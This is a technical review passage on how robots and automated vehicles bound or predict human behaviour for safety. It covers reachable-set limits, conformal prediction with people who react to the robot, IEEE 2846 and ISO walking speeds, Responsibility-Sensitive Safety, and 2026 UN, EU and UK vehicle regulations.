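### Limits wide enough for every recorded movement

A designer can avoid estimating small probabilities by choosing physical limits that contain every movement people have been observed to make. Pereira and Althoff (2017), in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, did this for people working beside a robot. They asked 38 volunteers aged 18 to 49 to punch and swing their arms as fast as possible, then set the limits of the allowed action set from the measured positions, speeds and accelerations.

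They then carried out conformance checking on a public collection of motion recordings. At each moment t in a recording, the model starts from the measured state x(t), allowing for measurement error, and computes the arm's forward reachable set R over the next τ seconds. The recorded arm must then satisfy:

arm position at t + τ is in R(x(t), τ)

A single recording that the model fails to cover disproves the claim that it covers every movement. The model covered all 96 recordings of everyday movements, including machining, handling objects and stumbling. It failed to cover some sport, dance and acrobatic movements because the arms moved faster than the volunteers' arms had. When Pereira and Althoff halved the speed and acceleration limits, the model failed to cover some everyday movements too. The same happened with a hand-speed limit taken from a safety standard, so the original limits were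 not needlessly wide.

If the 96 recordings were a random sample of everyday movements, finding no exceptions would show only that fewer than about 3% of such movements exceed the limits. Anatomy is stronger support for the limits, since muscles and joints can only accelerate an arm so fast. But the volunteers may not have reached that maximum. Their highest elbow accelerations were 524 and 676 rad/s² in the two directions, while an earlier study cited by Pereira and Althoff measured average maxima of 800 and 780 rad/s². The earlier participants rested their arms on a flat surface, so the two studies are not exactly comparable.

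Pereira and Althoff suggest that a robot could ignore acrobatics because workshop rules usually forbid them. They leave the choice of which movements the robot must account for to legislators and standards committees. Like a likelihood threshold, that choice excludes some movements, but without a stated probability.

The method works best when predicting a short time ahead. Pereira and Althoff tested predictions up to 50 milliseconds ahead, while the motorway study used two seconds. A car that can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² could move 6 m sideways in that time, so a prediction based only on physical limits would block the neighbouring lanes, as the wide Gaussian tube did.

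### Using the rules people follow

Cheng and colleagues suggest combining statistics with rules that people follow when they interact. They would write these rules as assume-guarantee contracts, in which each party promises to behave in a certain way as long as the others keep their promises. In their example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. If everyone keeps the contract, the robot can remove that action from the allowed action set without estimating its probability. A learned model would still predict what people do within the rules.

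A computer can use such rules only if someone states them precisely. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues took motorway rules from German traffic law, an international convention and court decisions, and wrote them in a notation for how events may follow one another. Software can then check whether a driver has obeyed them.

Relying on rules is difficult because people break them. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* checked selected traffic recordings against a formal definition of safe driving and found that violations were "not frequent", but they could still be far too frequent for safety. If drivers break a rule in one encounter in 10,000, a robot that relies on it is unprepared 10,000 times as often as the 10⁻⁸ target allows. Researchers would again need recordings of about 300 million encounters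 without a violation to show that drivers break the rule less than once in 100 million encounters.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach replaces one challenge with another, since designers would have to find rules that people "must surely obey". A rule against misleading others is especially hard to rely on, because people can break it without meaning to. A driver who slows down to let someone merge and then decides there isn't room has given the same false signal as one who meant to deceive.

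## Calibrated prediction errors, and people who react to the robot

A designer can measure how wrong the robot's past predictions were, even without a rule that people are certain to obey or a model that gives the right probability for rare actions. Conformal prediction turns the measured errors into a distance for the robot to keep. It works with any predictor and any distribution of errors.

### From past errors to a radius

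Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic version before adapting it to people who react. The robot predicts one path for the person. After each recorded encounter, the designer finds the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment, and treats that as the encounter's error. If there are N errors, and the designer accepts a larger error than the radius in a share α of future encounters, the radius is:

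r = the k-th smallest error, with k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

At every moment of its plan, the robot stays at least r plus its usual safety margin away from the person's predicted position. Each error used to set r is the largest in its encounter, so r covers the person's whole path and the designer does not have to add up risks step by step.

With 99 recordings and α at 0.05, k is 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 m and the safety margin is 0.5 m, the robot stays at least 1.1 m from the person's predicted position. If the next encounter is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 recorded errors. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the radius.

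A small α needs many recordings. If k is greater than N, there is no k-th error to use, and Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set the radius to infinity. For a finite radius, (N + 1)(1 − α) must be at most N, which means:

N ≥ 1/α − 1

Calibration requires 19 recordings for α = 0.05, with the largest error as the radius, and 999 for α = 0.001. Reaching the 10⁻⁸ that Cheng and colleagues say road use needs would require almost 100 million.

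### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over people and situations, so the rate can be much lower for some of them. Suppose 95% of people in the room with two doors use the left-hand one. A radius that contains 99% of their paths and only 19% of the paths to the right-hand door still contains 95% of all paths, but it fails about four times in five when someone heads for the right-hand door.

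The 95% is also an average over the sets of recordings that the designer might have collected. Binny and Dixit point out that the guarantee strictly requires new recordings for every new encounter, whereas designers usually calibrate once and reuse the result. With 99 recordings and α at 0.05, the designer has a 5% chance of getting a radius that contains less than 91% of future encounters.

To guard against an unlucky set, a designer can choose a larger error from the list. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do this by replacing α with:

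α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With 1,000 recordings, α at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, they use the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st given by the basic formula.

### When the new plan changes what people do

The argument about 100 equally likely places depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded encounters and the new one is equally likely. Independent encounters drawn from the same distribution meet this condition. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations as "all too common" and warns that they can make prediction sets misleading. For example, a radius calibrated in the morning may fail at lunchtime, when more people use the door to the canteen.

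The designer can fix that by recording at lunchtime too. A change that the robot causes is harder to fix. Suppose a car drives slowly while the designer records pedestrians, who cross calmly and stay close to their predicted paths. The prediction errors are small, so the calibrated radius is small, and the car now drives faster and passes closer to people. Pedestrians start to hesitate or jump back, which they did not do in the recordings. New recordings would give a new radius, but that would change the car's plan and people's behaviour again.

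Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift, because the change comes from the robot's own controller.

### Widening the radius before each new plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by putting a limit on how much people's behaviour can change from one plan to the next. They start with a radius large enough to be safe under the first plan, say 2 m. The robot carries out that plan in many encounters, and the designer calculates a calibrated error q from the recordings. This q is valid only for the plan that the robot has just used, so they widen it before changing the plan:

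new radius ≥ q + β_T × largest change in the robot's commands

The reaction bound β_T is the most a person's path can shift per unit change in the robot's commands over an encounter of T steps. It is unrelated to the rationality coefficient β. The robot then uses the new plan, the designer records again, and the process repeats.

The new commands depend on the new radius, so the designer cannot simply calculate one and then the other. One solution is to try different radii, computing a plan for each, until the inequality holds. A quicker one uses a second bound, on how much the commands change for each metre of change in the radius. Multiplying the two bounds gives κ, the distance in metres that a person's path might shift for each metre of change in the radius. The smallest acceptable radius is then:

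r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ), if q is at most r_old

r_new = (q − κ r_old) / (1 − κ), if q is larger than r_old and κ is below 1

If the old radius is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 m. Reducing the radius by 0.8 m could shift people's paths by another 0.4 m, and adding that to q gives 1.2 m. If the next recordings also give a q of 0.8 m, the radius falls to 0.93 m.

The more strongly people react to the robot, the more a radius that is too small has to grow. Suppose the radius is 0.8 m and q rises to 1 m. The new radius is 1.2 m if κ is 0.5, but 2.8 m if κ is 0.9. It has to exceed q because widening the radius also changes the robot's plan, which might provoke a further reaction. If κ is 1 or more, no wider radius satisfies the inequality.

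With these conditions met, each new plan is safe in at least a fraction 1 − α of encounters, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as the planner can find a path that keeps the required distance. Each update has its own chance δ of using an unlucky set of recordings, so a designer who expects 20 updates needs a smaller δ to be confident about all of them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove that the radius converges, but only if κ is below one third.

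### A simulated pedestrian and five simulated drones

In the first experiment by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and moves away from a car, faster the closer the car comes. The car's predictor leaves out this reaction. The researchers allowed 10% of encounters to fail and simulated 1,000 encounters for each update. With their method, the radius shrank to about 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stayed inside it at least as often as required.

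Recalibrating without the extra widening failed at first. The car initially kept far from the pedestrian, who hardly reacted, so the prediction errors were small. These small errors produced a small radius, which let the car come much closer, and the pedestrian then almost always left the predicted region. The rate of staying inside the region recovered only after the radius had stabilised. Two methods that calibrated a single time produced a radius of about 0.54 m, and the pedestrian almost never stayed inside it.

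Many of these departures would have made a collision less likely, because this pedestrian always reacts by moving directly away from the car. Real people may also freeze or speed up to get across first, but the experiment included neither reaction.

In the second experiment, one simulated drone flew among five others. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues started with a radius of 8 m and set κ at 0.6. The first calibrated error was 1.31 m, which gave a new radius of 3.82 m, and by the fifth update the radius was about 1 m. The drone made better progress towards its goal as the radius shrank. None of the four methods they compared led to a collision, probably because the other drones had learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions. The experiment shows that the method can reduce unnecessary caution, but not that the widening prevents crashes. The proof that the radius settles down requires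 a smaller κ than the one they used, although the radius did settle down in this case.

### Can anyone know how strongly people react?

The guarantee depends on β_T, which must hold whatever a person intends. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that a small change in the robot's plan causes at most a proportionally small change in the person's path. This assumption is reasonable for someone who steps a little further aside when a robot passes a little closer.

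The assumption is less reasonable when a person is making a decision. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if an approaching car is doing less than 5 m/s and waits otherwise. Changing the car's speed from 5.1 to 4.9 m/s could then change the pedestrian's position by several metres. For any finite β_T the designer chooses, a small enough change in speed across 5 m/s will violate it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a pedestrian's decision to cross as an example of how a car's plan affects people, but their assumption does not allow for such an abrupt switch.

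Calculating β_T from a model of the person can also give a number too large to be useful. The formula adds up how much an early difference in the person's position could grow over the encounter. For a 50-step encounter, the sum is 50 if differences cannot grow, but about 1,160 if they can grow by 10% per step.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from data instead. The designer tries a range of radii, compares the resulting paths and uses the steepest change as the estimate. Under some assumptions, this gives an upper bound that holds with a stated confidence, so the whole guarantee holds with slightly less confidence. But rare, strong reactions may not occur in the trials, so the estimate has the same difficulty with rare behaviour as the motorway models.

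The designer also needs a starting radius that is known to be safe, and a very large one may leave the robot with no path in a small room. Recording encounters outside a simulator would also be risky. With a 10% failure allowance, up to 100 of the 1,000 encounters used for each update could be unsafe. In each encounter, the robot follows a fixed sequence of commands without adjusting to what the person does.

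### Waiting for the radius to settle

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate after each round, but they do not need a safe starting radius. Their robot begins with a radius of zero and moves it most of the way towards each newly calibrated value, which makes other agents' behaviour change more gradually. They look for a fixed point, a radius that leads to recordings from which the designer would calculate the same radius again.

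They prove that the process reaches a fixed point if reactions are weak enough, so this method also depends on how strongly others react. Their guarantee applies only at the fixed point. Before that the robot may be dangerous, and in test runs with one other vehicle, it collided 43% of the time when it used no radius.

They tested it on simulated vehicles that avoid one another, allowing 15% of predictions to miss with one other vehicle and 10% with two.

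| Other vehicles | How the robot sets its radius | Collisions | Positions outside the radius | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No radius | 43% | – | 57% |
| One | Calibrates once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| One | Recalibrates repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| One | Recalibrates and retrains the predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% |
| Two | No radius | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Two | Calibrates once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
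| Two | Recalibrates repeatedly | 1% | 11% | 87.5% |
| Two | Recalibrates and retrains the predictor | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

Calibrating only once made the robot too cautious with one other vehicle, sometimes to the point of deadlock, and too optimistic with two. A designer therefore cannot assume that an old radius will always be too large, or always too small, once others react to the robot.

With two other vehicles, repeated recalibration slightly missed its 10% target. The percentages are shares of individual predictions, so the share of encounters with at least one miss is probably higher. When Binny and Dixit continued past the fourth round, the radius started to change again, which they take as a sign that the fixed point is unstable. A small change between two rounds therefore doesn't prove that the radius has settled.

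Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that some reactions are too strong for any guarantee of this kind. They define L as the most that the probability of any event can change per unit change in the predictor. If L can be 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee both the stated rate and an informative prediction in every possible environment. Their proof uses two environments that look almost identical whichever predictor is in use but settle at opposite outcomes. The data cannot reliably tell them apart, so the only prediction that is always safe is one that includes every possible outcome. A robot using that prediction would have to allow for the person being anywhere.

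If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data it needs grows as 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, it needs four times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. These are worst-case results, and Mahrous and Di Pietro take their examples from areas such as lending. L also depends on how one measures the difference between two predictors, so the results do not show whether pedestrians react too strongly.

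### Controlling the size of errors in a crowd

Ordinary conformal prediction counts an error that is slightly too large and one that is far too large as one miss each. Conformal risk control takes the size into account. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use it to set the safety margin λ of a control barrier function, the kind of filter that limits how fast a robot may use up its remaining margin. For each recorded moment, they calculate:

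loss = max{0, |true safety value − predicted safety value| − λ}

They choose the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average loss, plus a correction for the number of recordings, at or below α. To turn this average into a probability, their theorem adds a further margin of (α + s)/p, where p is the accepted probability of failure and s measures how much conditions have changed since the recordings. With α at 0.01 and no change in conditions, the extra margin is 0.1 for a 10% failure probability and 1 for a 1% failure probability. They note that s is hard to compute but expect it to be small if conditions change gradually.

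This guarantee covers one time step, and one of their simulations has 80 steps, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher.

In Gonzales and colleagues' crowd simulations, the robot collided in 38.8% of runs and reached its goal in 96.4% when it had no calibrated margin. With a fixed margin, it collided in 10.2% and reached its goal in 31.6%. With a margin that a neural network adjusted to the situation, it collided in 3% and reached its goal in 84.8%. The adaptive version is the best compromise, but its rate of safety violations was still 53.2%, though most of these did not lead to a collision. They acknowledge that it misses their 99% target because the network's estimates of the margin are imperfect.

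They trained their model of human behaviour on recordings of real pedestrians with no robots present. The simulated people can respond to the robot's position and speed, but only in ways the model learned from how pedestrians respond to each other. The collision rates may therefore differ if people treat a robot differently from a fellow pedestrian.

Some methods keep recalibrating during the encounter. Their guarantees usually cover the average miss rate over a long time, so they can still hold despite a run of misses around one person. The radius can also become unstable. In tests reported in *CoCoNav* (2026), a standard adaptive method repeatedly increased its uncertainty to infinity when conditions changed, while two methods that kept the uncertainty bounded always reached the goal in a simulated crowd of eight pedestrians.

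### Robots whose reactions the designer knows

The reaction bound is easier to justify when all the agents are robots. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the widening method to teams of cooperating robots. They calculate one error for each type of robot in each mission, and can allow a set number of robots to exceed their margins, such as one in a team of five. The guarantee applies after every update, and if no suitable new margin exists, the team returns to its cautious starting margin.

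In one simulation, six drones share the weight of a load. Cherenson and Panagou derived the reaction bounds from the drones' controllers and known limits on the forces involved, and every change they observed was within those bounds. The two types of drone met their requirements in 99.9% and 96.1% of missions, against a target of 90%. In another simulation, with robots moving in formation, the success rate fell below the target when Cherenson and Panagou left out the allowance for reactions.

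These results support the mathematics, but they do not help a designer find the bound for people. Cherenson and Panagou knew how their drones would respond because they had specified the controllers, whereas a designer has no such specification for how strongly a pedestrian will respond to a robot.

| Method | What it guarantees | When the guarantee applies | What it assumes about reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
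| Basic conformal prediction | The person stays within the radius at the stated rate | While people behave as they did in the recordings | The robot's plan does not affect them |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Encounters are safe at the stated rate | After every update | The designer knows a bound on them |
| Binny and Dixit | Prediction errors stay within the radius at the stated rate | Once the radius has settled | They are weak enough for it to settle |
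| Gonzales and colleagues | The robot stays safe with a chosen probability | For one time step | Conditions differ little from the recordings |
| Cherenson and Panagou | Enough robots stay within their error margins | After every update | The designer can calculate a bound on them |

### Intent inside the average

Conformal prediction can produce a radius without information about which door a person wants, but the radius still depends on how many of the recorded people used each door. Suppose the robot always predicts a path to the left-hand door. People who use that door stay within 0.5 m of the prediction, while people who use the right-hand door end up about 3 m from it. If four of the 99 recorded people used the right-hand door, the 95th smallest error is at most 0.5 m, and the robot makes no allowance for people going that way. If five did, the 95th smallest error is about 3 m, and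 the robot keeps that far from everyone's predicted path in a room 6 m wide.

Adding one person to the recordings makes the radius six times as large. The smaller radius would not protect someone heading for the right-hand door, and the larger one would make the robot stop even for someone who had intended to go left all along.

Better inference of intent would help with both problems. If the robot could predict the correct door in more than 95% of encounters, the radius could stay close to 0.5 m. In the earlier example, where both doors were equally likely at first, the robot gave the left-hand door a probability of only 0.75 after the person had walked 2 m towards it. If that probability is accurate, the robot would predict the wrong door in about a quarter of such encounters, and a 95% radius would have to be about 3 m. Calibration would correctly show that the robot's predictions were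 not good enough, but would not improve them.

A designer could calibrate separately for groups that the robot can recognise, such as people looking to the right. The 95% would then apply within each group, and each group would need at least 19 recordings. The designer cannot do the same for people who want the right-hand door, because the robot cannot identify them when it chooses a radius.

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) calibrates a set of possible intents instead of a region around a predicted path, and argues that this captures varied interactions more naturally. In the room example, the set could include both doors until the evidence ruled one out. The robot could then avoid a narrow path to each door without avoiding all the floor between them.

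Calibration therefore removes the need to infer intent only if an average error rate is enough and people keep behaving as they did in the recordings. For a decision about one person, the average does not show what that person intends. If people react to the robot, the designer must also judge whether a new plan could make a waiting person decide to go. Recordings made under the old plan may not include anyone who faced that choice.

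## Limits on human behaviour set by standards and regulations

Designers who cannot infer a person's intent, and whose recordings of human behaviour may not cover a new situation, still have to decide which behaviour the robot must handle. Standards and regulations often settle this by requiring machines to cope with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. For automated driving, IEEE (2022) defines the term as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

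The definition doesn't give a minimum rate. Read literally, it covers any action that someone has recorded often enough to count, so the list of foreseeable actions would grow with every new dataset. IEEE seems to intend something narrower. In its slides, it asks whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to suddenly jump sideways into the road, and presents foreseeable behaviour as the more sensible alternative. But people do sometimes step out suddenly, and researchers could measure how often with enough recordings.

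### Seven scenarios with blank limits

IEEE 2846, which the association published in April 2022, turns the definition into an allowed action set for each of several driving scenarios. The slides, which describe the final draft, list seven. For each one, the working group asked which movements could bring another road user closer to the car and put a limit on those. These are some of the limits for pedestrians:

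| Scenario | Movements with a limit |
|---|---|
| The car drives behind the pedestrian | Braking |
| The car drives beside the pedestrian | Sideways speed, sideways acceleration, reaction time |
| The pedestrian crosses at or near a crosswalk | Forward speed, rate of turning, reaction time |
| Something hides the pedestrian at a junction | Braking, rate of turning, forward and sideways acceleration |

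Each limit is an inequality such as v ≤ v_max, and the designer has to choose v_max. Published measurements vary widely. IEEE's slides list average speeds of 1.5 and 1.93 m/s for pedestrians on crosswalks, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed.

IEEE's working group has since published IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to choosing the values, identifying which scenario applies, and updating the limits as a scenario develops. The original standard does not cover errors in prediction and perception, and it expressly does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

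### Limits from a university campus

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, estimated some of the missing limits from almost three hours of drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The recordings included 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Their software treated each car in turn as the automated one, found the road users in a given scenario with it, and took the highest value recorded for each type of movement as the limit.

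| Limit for pedestrians | Walking beside the road (4,416 cases) | Crossing away from a crosswalk (1,464 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed | 0.22 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.59 m/s² | 6.04 m/s² |
| Forward speed | No limit needed | 8.24 m/s |
| Forward acceleration | No limit needed | 6.45 m/s² |

Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the pavement, 1 m from the path of a car doing 50 km/h, the speed limit on the campus. If they moved sideways at 0.22 m/s, they would reach the car's path in 4.5 seconds, and the car would travel 63 m in that time. If they turned and walked into the road at 1.5 m/s, they would get there in 0.7 seconds, after the car had travelled about 9 m. The car needs 16 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s², even with no reaction time.

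The 0.22 m/s limit could not have covered that pedestrian, because it describes people who stayed on the pavement. It applies to the first scenario, which Certad and colleagues define as one in which the pedestrian's and the car's paths are not expected to meet. People who cross, or are about to, belong to the other scenario. A car that relies on the limit has to know beforehand that the person will stay on the pavement, so the designer still has to infer intent.

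The maximum is also a weak limit for people who do stay on the pavement. If the next pedestrian is like the recorded ones, their chance of exceeding it is 1 in 4,417, by the ranking argument from conformal prediction. A car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day would meet someone who exceeds the maximum every four or five days, and the maximum does not show by how much. The 4,416 cases are also not independent, because the same pedestrian counts as a new case for each car that passes.

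With fewer cases, the method can produce limits that designers should not use. None of the 73 cyclists beside a car moved towards it, so the method sets their maximum sideways speed towards the car at zero. By the 3/n rule, up to 4% of cyclists could still move towards it. Certad and colleagues warn that their limit for pedestrians walking in front of a car may not be representative, because it rests on three cases. Their work is more useful for showing how to extract limits than for providing numbers to use on another street.

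### Calculating what is foreseeable and preventable

A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping uses the same term. A car with the system switched on "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) proposes a way to calculate both foreseeability and preventability.

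They call a situation foreseeable if drivers meet it often enough. Suppose a type of situation occurs n times per hour, and x stands for its details, such as how hard the car ahead brakes. The designer chooses a threshold ε, in events per hour, and looks for a range of x that satisfies:

n × P(x is outside the range) = ε

Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, which gave 63 hours of recordings. The car ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. If ε is set to 0.1 per hour, the foreseeable range has to include 99.5% of these events, and the remaining 0.5% count as unforeseeable.

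De Gelder and Op den Camp estimated the range by smoothing all the recorded events into a probability distribution and, separately, by fitting a curve to the most extreme 10%. The two methods give quite different limits. Their figures in the table are averages over a whole braking manoeuvre. The German figure is from a national rule on what a lane-keeping system may assume about the vehicle in front. IEEE cites this rule as a precedent.

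| Basis for the limit | Hardest braking expected from the car ahead |
|---|---|
| Highest of 328 campus cases (Certad and colleagues) | 2.01 m/s² |
| Curve fitted to extremes, ε = 0.1 per hour | 2.34 m/s² |
| Smoothed distribution, ε = 0.1 per hour | 3.01 m/s² |
| Curve fitted to extremes, ε = 0.01 per hour | 3.36 m/s² |
| Smoothed distribution, ε = 0.01 per hour | 5.41 m/s² |
| German rule | 10 m/s² |

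Given the same recordings and threshold, one method classifies a car braking at 4 m/s² as foreseeable and the other does not. De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that there is no objective truth to compare such results against. They also estimate that the method needs roughly 1/ε hours of data, so their 63 hours are too few even for ε = 0.01.

Both thresholds are only illustrations and would be far too loose for a fleet. With ε at 0.01 per hour, 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would meet about 100 "unforeseeable" events a day for each type of situation. Cheng and colleagues' target for road use corresponds to an ε of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would require about 280,000 hours of recordings by the 1/ε estimate.

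They define a collision as preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could avoid it. They simulated such a driver, who had an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds and could brake at up to 6 m/s². In one version of the test, a collision under given conditions counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it more than half the time. For example, if the car ahead slows by 85% at 5 m/s², the collision is preventable when that car was initially travelling at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s.

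The simulated driver seems much worse than a skilled human. It crashed in about 0.08% of events where the car ahead braked and 0.2% of those where another car cut in. Given how often these events occur, that amounts to one crash every 39 hours of driving. Cheng and colleagues' upper estimate for real drivers works out at one every 28,000 hours. A regulator who adopted this simulated driver as a benchmark would treat many collisions as unpreventable and excuse an automated car for crashes that most people avoid. De Gelder and Op den Camp do say that anyone using the method to assess real risk would need evidence that the driver model is realistic.

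### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A limit on how hard the car ahead may brake becomes a following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, set out this set of rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). If the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, the rear car must stay at least this far behind:

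d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. After responding, it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max, which is the only limit the formula places on the other driver's behaviour.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b_min is 5 m/s². The rear car must stay 19.7 m behind if b_max is the German figure of 10 m/s², but only 11.5 m behind if b_max is 5.41 m/s², the highest of the calculated limits. If the front car braked at 10 m/s² when the gap was 11.5 m, and the rear car accelerated and then braked as the formula assumes, the rear car would hit it at about 33 km/h.

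RSS also has limits for sideways movement, and rules about right of way and blocked views. It requires a car never to cause a collision, rather than never to be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot escape a driver who swerves into it. The car therefore doesn't have to keep enough distance to stay safe from every possible violation by others. But once it has noticed a violation, it must respond. It has to give way to someone who wrongly takes priority, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

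Once someone exceeds the limits, the car must do what it can, but it cannot guarantee safety, and a pedestrian can be hurt just as badly when the collision is their own fault.

Certad and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study that searched for good RSS parameter values and found that assertive driving could be the most useful while staying within the safety limits. Such a search can balance speed against safety as defined in the model, but it can't show whether real drivers stay within b_max.

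### Walking speeds for factory robots

Standards for factory machinery specify how fast people are assumed to move. ISO 13855, whose current edition dates from 2024, covers how far from a dangerous machine its safety sensors must detect a person. It assumes that people walk towards the machine at 1.6 m/s and reach for it at 2 m/s. The designer multiplies the speed by the time the machine takes to stop, and adds an allowance for how far someone could reach past the sensor before it detects them. If a robot arm takes half a second to stop, the distance at walking speed is 0.8 m before the allowance is added.

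ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, uses the same kind of calculation for robots that share space with people. Its 2025 edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, earlier guidance on collaborative robots. Under that guidance, if a robot does not measure a person's speed, the calculation must use an approach speed of 1.6 m/s along the most direct route. This is the worst case for direction but a typical speed, so it covers someone who turns round without warning but not someone who runs, as in the stopping example.

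The main evidence for the two speeds is that they have been used for a long time. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 described them as proven in practical experience, and left out running, jumping and falling. Some people exceed them even when walking. One laboratory study in IEEE's list found an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If those speeds follow a bell curve, about 31% of walkers exceed 1.6 m/s.

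The excess is usually small. At 1.8 m/s, the highest laboratory walking speed in the same list, a person covers 10 cm more in half a second than the standard assumes, and the allowance for reach may cover that distance. Decades of use are reasonable evidence that the assumed speed is adequate for a fixed machine in a workshop where people are trained and seldom run, but weaker evidence for a mobile robot in a hospital corridor or a railway station.

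### Rules for automated vehicles in late 2026

The newest vehicle rules rely less on "reasonably foreseeable" and more on comparison with a good driver. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving on 24 June 2026. The draft required an automated car to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, reports that the car's driving must not cause a collision, but that the text sets no quantitative performance requirements.

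The regulation does not bind anyone directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of it into national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds that it can't. A companion regulation, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) circulated it on 30 July, and it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

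The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles, uses "reasonably foreseeable" for the ordinary situations that a vehicle meets in normal operation. It classes unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence" separately, as critical scenarios that call for emergency operation. Manufacturers therefore cannot dismiss an action just because it is rare. Overall, a vehicle is judged by whether it increases risk compared with a manually driven one in similar service. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current version dates from March 2026.

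In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Like the UN text, the Act does not specify how to measure this level of safety.

A good driver also doesn't stop for everything, and the UN drafts forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a British proposal to clarify this ban. Under the proposal, an automated car could still make others adjust their speed in normal ways, such as when it joins a main road or waits to turn. A manufacturer therefore has a legal reason not to set the likelihood threshold too low, but it has no number for this lower limit either.

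GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes another proposal, which distinguishes road users who know the traffic rules from those who can't be expected to respond predictably, such as children and animals. Manufacturers would have to account for this difference in their safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe. This would help when a car can recognise that a person is a child, but not when an inattentive adult appears attentive.

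### Who should choose the threshold?

At present, developers make most of the choices. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tests its cars in situations where another road user behaves unexpectedly, and compares the cars with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo selects situations its cars might reasonably meet, "even if rarely", including ones where a driver runs a red light at high speed.

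This benchmark is much stricter than the simulated driver of de Gelder and Op den Camp. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it had to respond to another road user's mistake. Kusano and colleagues note that no human driver always performs at that level, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. They do not weight the situations by how often each occurs, so the tests do not give an overall crash rate. Waymo chose the situations, the simulated driver and the way of combining the scores, and a less careful company could choose all three to suit its own cars.

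Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised this problem in its comments on the UN draft. It argued that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria, and that an independent party should check the manufacturer's safety case. Otherwise, the decision about whether a car is safe enough "rests solely with the manufacturer". It also asked for miles driven to be reported along with crashes, because the number of crashes alone does not give a crash rate.

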